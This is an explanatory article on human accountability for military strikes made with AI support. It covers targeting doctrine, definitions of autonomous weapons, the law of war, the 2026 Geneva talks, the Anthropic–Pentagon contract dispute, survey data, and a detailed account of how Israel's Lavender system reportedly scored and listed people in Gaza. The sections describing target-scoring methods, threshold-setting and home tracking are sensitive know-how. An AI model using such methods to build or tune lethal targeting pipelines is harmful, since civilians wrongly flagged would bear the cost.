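# Human accountability for lethal decisions made with AI support

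## How a decision to strike is made, and the terms of the debate

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift surveillance data, propose targets and, in some weapons, choose what to hit. Many governments, militaries and AI companies hold that a machine may recommend a use of force, but a human must decide on it and answer for it. The value of this norm, the recommend-don't-decide rule, depends on what the human does between the machine's output and the strike, and on what happens to that human, or to the state, if the strike kills people it should not have killed.

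In a hypothetical strike, software that compares drone footage with intercepted phone traffic flags a two-storey building at the edge of a town as a probable weapons store, with a score of 87 out of 100. An intelligence analyst looks at the footage, sees nothing that contradicts the flag and passes the building on to a commander, who approves an attack. That night an aircraft drops one bomb on the building, which holds no weapons and where two families are asleep.

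### The people between the flag and the bomb

Armed forces call choosing targets and matching weapons to them "targeting". Training material from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff describes it as a cycle with six steps: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, the mission and an assessment afterwards. People therefore make the first choices before the software has flagged anything. Someone has already decided that weapons stores are worth attacking, and someone has approved the rules of engagement, the orders on when the force may shoot and at what.

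NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) shows how much staff work then goes into a single building. The building starts on a list of unvalidated candidates while analysts record what and where it is, what function it serves and why it matters. Once validated, it can go on a joint target list or a restricted one, and staff can consider it for a "target nomination list". (In the debate about AI, "nomination" more broadly means proposing a person, object or place as a target before anyone has approved an attack, so it includes the software's flag.) In the US military, intelligence officers, operations officers and a legal adviser review each target. Planners choose a weapon and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the unintended casualties and destruction. Someone with the authority to permit the attack then approves it. The aircrew still has to find the building, recognise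 it and release the bomb. Afterwards analysts assess the result, which gives the force a chance to discover any mistake.

Listing a target does not by itself authorise a strike. Under the NATO doctrine, the word "target" does not imply that an attack would be lawful, and a legal assessment must come before any engagement. Outlook India (2026) reports that Israel's military describes a similar process, in which analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and operational commanders decide whether to strike.

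Few of these steps are possible when time is short. A truck carrying a rocket launcher, for example, may be gone in ten minutes, which may not leave time for the legal review that a strike on a building allows. Older US Department of Defense doctrine separates planned targets from targets of opportunity, which turn up during operations. NATO also has a category for fights so immediate that neither its deliberate procedure nor its faster "dynamic" one is feasible, and it exempts close combat and self-defence from both.

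Even in the slow version, no one in the chain makes the whole decision alone. The analyst in the hypothetical strike has seen the footage but cannot order an attack, and the commander who can order it may have seen only a summary. The pilot has coordinates and a view from several kilometres up. Each can reasonably assume that someone else has checked the target.

### Software that proposes and weapons that select

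The software in the invented strike is a decision-support system, which analyses data and proposes targets or actions to a person, who must act before anyone uses force. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s, when they used hand-written decision trees; machine learning has since replaced many of the hand-written rules with patterns drawn from large bodies of data. The paper distinguishes systems that process intelligence from systems that nominate targets. Its example of an intelligence-processing system is MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir, which merges satellite, radar, acoustic and social-media data and alerts users when conditions they have set are met. Israel's Gospel is a target-nominating system that proposes buildings and infrastructure.

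Wood and colleagues think nomination is the more troubling use because it lets people offload the choice of whom or what to attack. They concede in a footnote that both uses can produce the same mistakes with the same severity. For example, if an image classifier labels a water tanker as a fuel truck, an analyst who then nominates the truck without AI help has made the choice alone, but based it on false information.

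The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the Pentagon had dropped the word "human" before "operator" from the 2012 wording, though the directive still defines an operator as a person. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, uses nearly the same definition. According to Outlook India's summary of the ICRC's account, such a weapon senses characteristics like heat, shape or speed and compares them with a preset target profile. Whoever activates it may not know which object it will hit, or when.

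With decision support, a person approves an attack on a particular building, whereas with an autonomous weapon, they approve an attack on whatever fits a profile in a certain area over a certain period. The distinction has little to do with how sophisticated the system is. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy radar emitters on its own in the early 1990s, and was arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A far more capable program that only ranks buildings for an analyst is not a weapon.

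The boundary is unclear in places. The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it can engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear under the directive whether the swarm may hunt them one by one, and whether the commander who approved the original attack would be responsible for an unlawful result.

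A reported strike raises the same difficulty. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. According to Outlook India's account of a *New York Times* investigation, operators directed the drone to the station, and software on board then picked the exact object to hit, apparently the propane tanks. The finding is based on recovered wreckage and on Ukrainian officials and specialists; Russia has not confirmed it. On this account, humans chose the station and a computer chose the tanks, so who chose the target depends on which of the two counts as the target.

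States have made slow progress towards settling such cases. In September 2026 they agreed on basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Their November conference in Geneva ended without binding rules but with a promise to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press reported in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (WFTV, 2026).

### In, on and out of the loop

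Much of the debate uses three terms for a person's role in a strike. A human is in the loop if they must act before any force is used, on the loop if they can only veto what the machine is about to do, and out of the loop if they have no part in it after activation. The invented strike has humans in the loop. A defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles unless a sailor stops it has a human on the loop.

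These are not agreed legal categories, and writers match them to the official terms differently. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised autonomous ones. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) instead calls on-the-loop weapons "semi-autonomous". The Pentagon's 2012 definition, reproduced in *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted a weapon as autonomous even if an operator could override it. Calling a weapon "only semi-autonomous" therefore doesn't make clear whether a person must approve an attack or can only stop it.

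*Warfare* treats the difference between a human being on the loop and out of the loop as one of degree. Its example is a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in an area. A commander can switch the gun off, but that hardly makes him a participant in each shot. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence may also allow human control, but a person's ability to monitor and react is much more limited than the machine's, so an operator may be unable to veto a shot in time.

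A weapon can also change category through a change in policy, without any change to its hardware. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", able to step in while the drone carries out a mission. According to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still make the final decision to engage, a policy requirement that would put a human in the loop.

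American policy may be changing. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, so the latest public edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Bloomberg reporters read the new text for a story that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. They found a chapter on the future that envisions a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since the official was describing present practice and the chapter describes what may come. But monitoring puts a human on the loop rather than in it, and the official's assurance covers only "critical" decisions.

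Even if everyone applied a label in the same way, it would only describe a design. It would tell readers where in the sequence a human acts, but not how well. In the invented strike, the label is the same whether the analyst studied the building for two hours or twenty seconds, whether she could see the footage behind the score or only the score, and whether or not the commander's superiors would have punished him for refusing. Wood and colleagues point out that the framing of a recommendation can incline people to accept it even when the whole decision is formally theirs. Psychologists also describe automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it misses, when other evidence should have prompted doubt.

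A person outside the loop can also exercise careful judgment. An officer might spend a day establishing that only enemy warships are in a stretch of sea, then activate an autonomous anti-ship weapon there. She is out of the loop at the moment of attack, but she may have judged more carefully than a colleague who clicked "approve" forty times that morning.

The most common term for adequate human judgment in a decision to strike is "meaningful human control", which means human involvement with enough knowledge, time and power to make the use of force a human decision. How much is enough is still disputed. The Pentagon prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", which also has no formal definition. Just Security reports that in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations called this vagueness deliberate, because the right level varies with the setting.

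### What the law of war requires someone to judge

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, defines more exactly what the judgment must be about. It imposes three duties in every attack: distinction, proportionality and precautions. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, but both accept the three principles as binding and dispute only some of the treaty's details.

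The principle of distinction, in Articles 48, 51 and 52, limits attacks to fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The commander in the hypothetical strike must therefore judge how the building is being used now, which may have changed since the software collected its data. States disagree about what to do when there is doubt. The protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object, such as a house, is serving a military purpose to presume that it is not. The United States recorded a reservation to the same presumption in the NATO doctrine, arguing that customary law contains no such rule and that the presumption might require more certainty than is possible in combat. Neither position establishes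 whether a score of 87 is enough to justify an attack.

The proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can help with part of this, such as estimating how many people sleep in a building. It cannot calculate whether four civilian deaths are excessive in relation to destroying a weapons store, because the two have no common unit. A person has to weigh them and be prepared to defend the result.

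Article 57 expressly places the duty to take precautions on those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give warning where circumstances permit. If it becomes apparent before impact that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive, the attack must stop, so the duty also applies to the pilot. Those bound by the duty must judge whether they have checked enough and what else they could check in the time they have. Whether reading a machine's score counts as verification is among the hardest questions that decision support raises.

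All three duties fall on people. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 likewise requires those who authorise, direct or operate autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The law assesses their decisions by what they could know. For objects with both civilian and military uses, NATO has commanders decide in good faith on the information available to them at the time. So if the invented commander's belief about the building was reasonable, he may have killed two families without breaking the law. The software's flag was part of the information he had, so a prosecutor and a defence lawyer would both use it as evidence.

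### Who answers, and in what sense

After a strike made with AI support, "responsible" can mean several things, and one can apply without the others. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, and it doesn't depend on a court. Accountability means having to explain an act and face consequences for it, whether criminal, disciplinary, civil or political. Criminal liability exposes an individual to punishment, and usually requires a court to find both a prohibited act and a mental element, meaning intent, knowledge or recklessness. Civil liability is a duty to compensate the people harmed, and it might fall on a soldier, a government or the company that wrote the software. State responsibility is a state's duty under international law to answer for its armed forces' violations, including by reparation, even if no individual is guilty of a crime.

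A government might pay the surviving relatives without admitting anything. The commander might lose his post even though no prosecutor could show recklessness, and the analyst might blame herself for years even though the inquiry clears her. An accountability gap exists when an unlawful killing has occurred and no person can properly be held accountable for it. Human Rights Watch has argued that fully autonomous weapons would produce such gaps. The danger seems smaller with decision support because a named person approves the strike, but this helps only if that person had a real choice. Any such strike therefore raises the questions of whether the human really decided and whether anyone answers for the decision if it was wrong.

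## The rule that machines recommend and humans decide, as states and companies have written it

No treaty contains the rule that machines recommend and humans decide. Governments have put versions of it into military policy, statements of principle and diplomatic reports, and at least one AI company has tried to hold the Pentagon to one by contract. The versions differ in who has to follow them and in what a person must do before a weapon fires.

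Most of the international drafting has happened in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They assigned the issue of autonomous weapons to a Group of Governmental Experts, which agreed on guiding principles in 2018 and 2019 and on a longer set of "elements" in September 2026. The other two main texts, both American, are the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in 2023 and invited other governments to endorse.

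### Four texts and what they require

None of the four requires a human to approve each attack, and only the declaration clearly extends to decision-support systems.

| Text | Does it bind? | Must a human approve each attack? | Does it cover decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Yes, but only inside the US Department of Defense, which can change it | No. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Not as such; it governs weapons |
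| Geneva guiding principles (2018, extended 2019) | No | No. Humans stay responsible for decisions to use weapons | Not expressly; their subject is autonomous weapons |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | No. It asks for training, senior oversight and a human chain of command | Yes |
| Geneva elements (September 2026) | No | No. They call for "control and human judgment" | No, unless the software is part of a weapon that can also attack by itself |

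The directive has the most practical force, because it sets rules for the people who design, buy and use American weapons. They must test the weapons in realistic conditions and submit them to legal review. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive that approval when the military need is urgent. But the directive is internal policy, so a secretary of defense could rewrite it without asking Congress. The 2023 version appears to be current. *Human Responsibility Retained*, an article by Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani for the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, treated it as current in May 2026, and Just Security did the same in July.

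Mako and Al-Thani take the directive to mean that commanders and operators must be able to understand a weapon, and to intervene and override it when necessary. They can't be required to approve every attack, because the directive permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The "appropriate" level of judgment can differ even between functions of a single weapon. A gun that defends a base against drones may need less real-time human input than a drone that circles over a city until it finds a target (a loitering munition).

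The group in Geneva agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 and added an eleventh in 2019. Their main point is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. In December 2021, the parties could agree only to recognise the principles, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. This was probably easy because the principles contain so little about conduct. A force could let a weapon pick its own targets for a week and still satisfy the principle on responsibility, as long as an officer answered for the results. Only the law of war, which the principles also affirm, would restrict the force.

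The Political Declaration has the widest scope, covering military AI in general, including software that helps commanders decide. More than 50 governments have endorsed it. Under it, governments should make sure that people who use such software understand its limits and can guard against automation bias, and that senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences. The declaration uses "should" throughout. An analyst who passes on a machine's nomination without looking at it would be ignoring her government's pledge, but the declaration provides no way to enforce that pledge.

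The September 2026 elements are more detailed than the older principles. A draft of the definition, in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told delegates on 4 September that the final version depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. On that reading, a drone that can find and hit targets alone would seem to count as autonomous even if its owners require an operator to approve every shot.

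He also clarified the phrase "specific group of targets," which matters for a drone swarm sent after a tank formation. If the officers planning the attack have picked out that formation, it counts as such a group and the exclusion for human-selected targets applies. If they have told the swarm to hunt for tanks in general, the weapon falls within the definition. His explanation did not cover a formation that scatters before the swarm arrives.

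### Control, judgment and responsibility

Much of the negotiation in Geneva has been about three words that apply at different moments: control, judgment and responsibility. Someone who controls a weapon can change what it does, or has limited in advance what it can do. Someone who exercises judgment has considered whether the target is military and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, perhaps hours before the attack. Someone who is responsible answers for the attack afterwards, and a person can be responsible even if they had little control and made no real judgment.

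An officer who studies a stretch of sea before activating an anti-ship weapon has used her judgment, so a rule that requires only judgment would allow the attack, even though she may lose control of the weapon at launch. A colleague who clicks "approve" on forty attacks may not have judged any of them, but a rule that requires only control would still allow all forty if control is defined narrowly as the power to say no.

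The United States has consistently preferred the term "judgment" to "control". At the March 2026 session, its delegates refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", the Lieber Institute article reports. They argue that the law of war already requires judgment where it matters, in distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that a fixed standard of control would put forces at a disadvantage against enemies who observe no such standard. They also worry that focusing on technical control of the machine will obscure the commander's accountability for the decision. Mako and Al-Thani give the example of a sailor on a destroyer in the Red Sea who launches a munition towards a suspected hostile boat. The munition tracks the boat and any escorts, and the sailor decides whether to authorise the attack. A rigid rule on control, they suggest, might force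 him to steer the munition by hand and make him too slow against a fast threat.

Few states seem to be demanding constant manual control, which is the demand this reply answers. Over 70 states backed a binding standard at the March session, and one of the two formulas they used, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", already allows the standard to vary with the setting. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether outsiders can hold a military to any standard. "Good faith" would matter a good deal in an investigation, because an officer would probably pass a good-faith test if he honestly believed the software, even if he'd had no means of checking it.

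The ICRC wants both words, with each defined. According to the Associated Press, it describes autonomous weapons as "unpredictable", unlike a bullet, whose trajectory is known. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) therefore treats control largely as limiting the weapon beforehand. It supports a ban on any autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. It would also ban those that target people, and would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Its example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service before the strike. No one is there to notice that the bus has changed use, whereas a tank remains a military target.

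Rosa Villar's *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* gives the American word a much stricter meaning. Villar, a doctoral researcher in international law at Aberdeen, thinks diplomats' preoccupation with control has let decision-support systems pass as safe because a human authorises each strike. She objects to software that turns raw data into a finished target profile. For example, a civilian loses legal protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, so the person approving an attack has to know what the civilian is doing at that moment, and a profile assembled from phone records doesn't show that. She doesn't object to software that only displays sensor data and leaves the assessment to people.

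Villar's conclusion that target-nominating software prevents operators from understanding the context seems too general. An operator who can open the footage behind a profile, and has an hour to watch it, may understand a good deal. Her argument is strongest when the operator sees only the profile. It still shows that a military could meet a requirement of human control, narrowly defined, without anyone judging the target.

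The word "control" does not by itself commit a government to much, either. At a preparatory meeting the week after the September agreement, Russia called human control an important means of complying with the law of war but said its forms and methods were for each state to decide, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia thus accepts the term, which Washington rejects, but still opposes new rules on human control.

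### What the September text lost

The draft that the ICRC reviewed in August was stronger than the text the group adopted. It called for autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and it contained four specific measures on how people should exercise judgment and control. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for the changes. It reports that the final text has no reference to those four qualities, to design and development, or to ethics, and that it refers only to the law of war, whereas the draft covered international law as a whole.

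The loss of traceability and explainability matters most for accountability. After an unlawful strike, an investigator has to work out what the machine detected and why it chose that target. If the weapon was not designed to record this, it is harder to tell a reckless commander from one misled by a faulty sensor.

Part of the bargaining took place out of public view. On 3 September the chair announced that the paragraphs on the human role would go to an informal evening session, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Switzerland warned the same day that the text was already the minimum it could accept and that further cuts would endanger the whole package. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

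The text still requires control and human judgment, but states read it differently. Türkiye put on record that the phrase creates no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. In its view, a weapon may also act autonomously within mission limits a human has already authorised. This is only one government's interpretation, but no one can enforce a competing one.

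The Argentine site Formosa Deportiva reposted a column attributed to Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch. The column accuses lawyers sent by Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin of weakening a provision that requires humans to review AI-generated targets before a strike. Published accounts of the text support only part of this. Human Rights Watch's list of cuts includes no such provision. The ICRC's summary of the earlier draft does describe a paragraph on human judgment and control, but it concerns autonomous weapons. A rule on reviewing target lists would have been out of place in a text about weapons that can attack without intervention.

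Roth may mean the general language on human judgment, where Washington did seek flexibility, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. If so, he is right that Washington pushed for weaker wording, but even the stronger wording would have done little for people on a list that software compiles and an officer approves. Roth acknowledges in his column that the Geneva text does not focus on the use of AI to choose targets for conventional weapons. His objection that the text covers war but not repression is better supported, since Human Rights Watch also reports that the scope was narrowed to the law of war.

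Governments discuss military AI more broadly in a separate UN process. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) is a briefing for one part of that process, the informal exchanges held in Geneva in June 2026 under General Assembly resolution 80/58. Decision-support systems have so far received less diplomatic attention than fully autonomous weapons.

### Two more years to "elaborate"

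The expert group passed its elements to the convention's Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reported. Treaty supporters had wanted a mandate to "negotiate" a legally binding instrument, which would have settled from the start that it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding agreement "is still open". Because the convention works by consensus, any government that opposes a treaty now can still block one in 2028.

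Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations at once. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline, and the ICRC supported him. Austria argued before the conference that another round of discussion would settle none of the points left open in September, and that without common rules each country would interpret the law for itself. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

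Counts of the treaty's supporters depend on what is being counted. By September, according to Human Rights Watch, 76 states had backed a move to negotiations, including 70 of the parties to the convention, a majority. Khaama Press, summarising Reuters, reported that around 100 states favoured binding rules within a fairly short time. The ICRC counts 163 states in support of a General Assembly committee resolution, which it reads as a call to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots (2026) dates that resolution to 29 October. None of these majorities could override an objection.

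The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to an international treaty. The United States, which already favoured a non-binding text in 2021, argues that existing law is sufficient and that arbitrary thresholds are dangerous. Russia went further, telling the September meeting that it saw no convincing argument for any new restriction or prohibition, and that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce the harm that attacks do. It also called discussion of the subject in other forums counterproductive. Khaama Press reported that Israel joined both countries in opposing the treaty plan in November. In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), Lex International, a group that funds campaign work, also counts India among the main opponents. China was more guarded and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

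Treaty supporters could negotiate their own agreement outside the convention, as a group of states did with anti-personnel mines. Campaigners were already suggesting this in 2021. Such a treaty could be stricter, but it would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, entered a contract dispute over who sets the limits on the military's use of AI. Anthropic was willing to supply the US military, but not for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon demanded access for any lawful use.

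Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal on weapons by saying that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved, and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not rule such weapons out for good. The Pentagon's spokesman replied that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons without human involvement, but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

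On that account, the two sides wanted roughly the same thing in practice but disagreed about who could guarantee it. The Pentagon reasonably argued that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how a country fights. A supplier could also cut off a tool during an operation because it read its own terms differently. But the Pentagon was asking Anthropic to rely on a policy that the department can revise and that does not prohibit autonomous weapons.

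OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the department. According to the Lieber Institute article, the agreement refers to existing policy requirements for human control. Such a clause adds little to the policy. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" human judgment but does not require a human to approve each attack, so a contract that forbids autonomous use only where policy requires human control still leaves a lot of room for autonomous use. If the department relaxed the policy, the limit in the contract would relax too, unless the agreement specifies the version in force at signing.

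The Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. The Lemkin Institute, an advocacy group that sides with Anthropic on this point, still referred to the company's blacklisting in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, War, and the New Dystopia* (2026) on 26 April. By then the Pentagon had found another supplier on terms closer to its own, although the courts had not made a final decision on the blacklisting.

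Anthropic's two exceptions did not cover decision support. Under its terms, the military could still use a model to help nominate targets for a person to approve, the kind of work the Pentagon does with its Maven system. Villar criticises the company's position for this reason, arguing that a red line at full autonomy implies that having a human authorise the strike is the main safeguard.

### What the public accepts

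A survey from January 2026 suggests that many people draw the line in about the same place. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) registered their hypotheses and then had the polling company Ipsos survey 9,000 people online, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate".

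Three of the uses were non-lethal: analysing satellite images to find supply routes, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that jam enemy communications. The other three involved lethal force. In one, AI identifies potential targets for future air strikes. In another, it suggests attack options during combat. In the third, a defence system detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

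In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, with larger gaps in Europe than in China and Taiwan. The system that kills without human intervention got the lowest average rating in every country, but that rating fell below the midpoint only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, which would put the British rating above it, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.) So most of these publics were lukewarm about fully autonomous killing but did not reject it. The item described a defensive system, and the researchers expect that an offensive one would have met more principled opposition.

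Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether respondents objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. This objection was almost unrelated to overall support for the six uses. A one-point increase in how beneficial people thought AI was for society went with 0.45 points more support, and a one-point increase in hawkishness with 0.17. The objection was more strongly associated with lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system (standardised coefficient −0.17), but even there the perceived benefits of AI were a much stronger predictor (0.74). People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. The researchers suggest that some respondents may fear falling behind an enemy that has it, though they can't confirm this from their data.

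These results make it somewhat easier politically for governments to let machines recommend. They come from nine fairly rich or powerful places and leave out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have closer experience of such weapons. The wording of the questions also limits what the results can show about human approval. The researchers class suggesting attack options during combat as a use with a human in the loop, but the question doesn't mention a human. Respondents had to imagine the person receiving the suggestion, and may well have pictured someone with the time and information to reject it.

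## How a machine's recommendation becomes a strike

When a person approves a target that software has recommended, other people have already made most of the choices that put it on the screen. They decided which data to collect, which traits to treat as suspicious and how high a score must be before a name goes on the list. The approver can see much more about these choices in some systems than in others. Militaries have used such systems in war, including Israel's targeting software in Gaza and the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. The evidence on the Israeli software comes mainly from anonymous officers and official denials, and the evidence on Maven comes mainly from the people who build, buy and study it.

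### From phone records to a score

Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings as targets, while a companion system, Lavender, rates people. Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers involved in using AI to generate targets during the Gaza war spoke to him anonymously. The Israeli military rejects much of what they said.

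According to the officers, the process started with surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. The officer who later approved a strike had no say in what the military collected and did not have to look at the raw data. Mistakes are easy to make at this stage because people in a war lose their phones or give them to relatives. One source said that no automatic method could reliably establish whose number was whose. If a record links a phone to the wrong man, every later step will also concern him.

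The software then needs features, the traits that raise or lower a person's score. Lavender learned them from the records of people the military already considered militants, and looked for the same traits in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples for a similar "target machine", though it does not name Lavender. They include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Bombing and evacuation orders would make many civilians change phones and move often too. In the book's design, people choose the features at first and the machine later finds more by itself, so nobody has decided that the habits it adds are suspicious.

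Human Rights Watch (2024) identified the likely technique as positive-unlabelled learning, based on a lecture that the unit's head of data science gave in 2023. The software gets a set of people whom the military has labelled as militants and a much larger unlabelled set, and searches the second set for people who resemble those in the first. Human Rights Watch believes the lecture described Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, and argues that the method depends heavily on guesswork. The technique has ordinary civilian uses and isn't guesswork in itself, but without a set of confirmed civilians, it is hard to know how often the software misclassifies civilians as militants.

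The labels in the training data matter as much as the method. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, some of them civil defence workers. Software trained on their phone records would learn to treat a civil servant's pattern of calls as a sign of militancy. Whoever compiled the training data had therefore taken a position on who legally counts as a fighter, perhaps without thinking of it as a targeting decision. An approver would see only the resulting rating, from 1 to 100.

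### Where to set the threshold

A rating has no consequences until someone sets the threshold above which a person is flagged. In an invented example, an area has 1,000,000 adults, of whom 30,000 are fighters. The software flags 90% of the fighters, which is 27,000 people, and 1% of everyone else. Even a 1% error rate produces 9,700 wrong flags, because it applies to 970,000 people. The list therefore has 36,700 names, of which 26% are non-fighters. If the software flagged only 0.3% of non-fighters and still flagged 90% of fighters, there would be 2,910 wrong flags, or about 10% of the list.

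Holding the other figures fixed favors the stricter setting, because a higher threshold usually also misses more fighters. The last row of the table assumes the stricter setting catches 80% of fighters.

| Fighters flagged | Non-fighters flagged | Length of list | Share of list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27,000 (90%) | 9,700 (1%) | 36,700 | 26% |
| 27,000 (90%) | 2,910 (0.3%) | 29,910 | 10% |
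| 24,000 (80%) | 2,910 (0.3%) | 26,910 | 11% |

Suppose an officer relaxes the threshold from the setting in the last row to the one in the first. He adds 9,790 people to the list, of whom 3,000 are fighters and 6,790 (69%) are not, although 74% of the whole list are still fighters. He has exposed those 6,790 people to attack when they would otherwise have been left out. In that sense he has partly decided who may be killed, even though he chose no one individually and may never see a name. An approver who sees only that a man is "above the threshold" can't tell whether he was on the stricter list or was added when the threshold was relaxed.

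A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that in Gaza, on days with too few targets, the military attacked at a lower threshold because superiors kept shouting for more. Four of the sources said Lavender had marked some 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. That figure does not measure how many people the military attacked or killed. B. said it was a peak, and that the number depended on how broadly "Hamas operative" was defined. When the definition was broad, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers too.

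The officers also said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found 90% of them correct. The military then approved the system for widespread use, and the sources said officers had to treat its output more or less as an order. If the sample's 10% error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, 3,700 of them were wrongly marked.

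There are reasons to doubt that it did. Sample size is the lesser problem, since even 300 names would put the true figure between about 87% and 93%. The bigger problem is that a check at one threshold can't give the error rate at a lower one, where the added names are the doubtful ones. Abraham also reports that the staff were checking for affiliation with Hamas, which runs a government as well as an armed wing. A ministry clerk who takes no part in the fighting is a civilian, so if the checkers counted such people as correctly identified, fewer than 90% of the people on the list were lawful targets.

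### From the list to the house

People on the list still had to be located before they could be attacked. The sources said that software linked each person to a family home, and that a program called Where's Daddy? alerted an officer when, judging by his phone, the person had gone in. Senior commanders had made the basic choice to bomb low-ranking suspects at home, and more junior officers could decide whom to track. One said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks was falling, and that in retrospect this seemed a serious decision.

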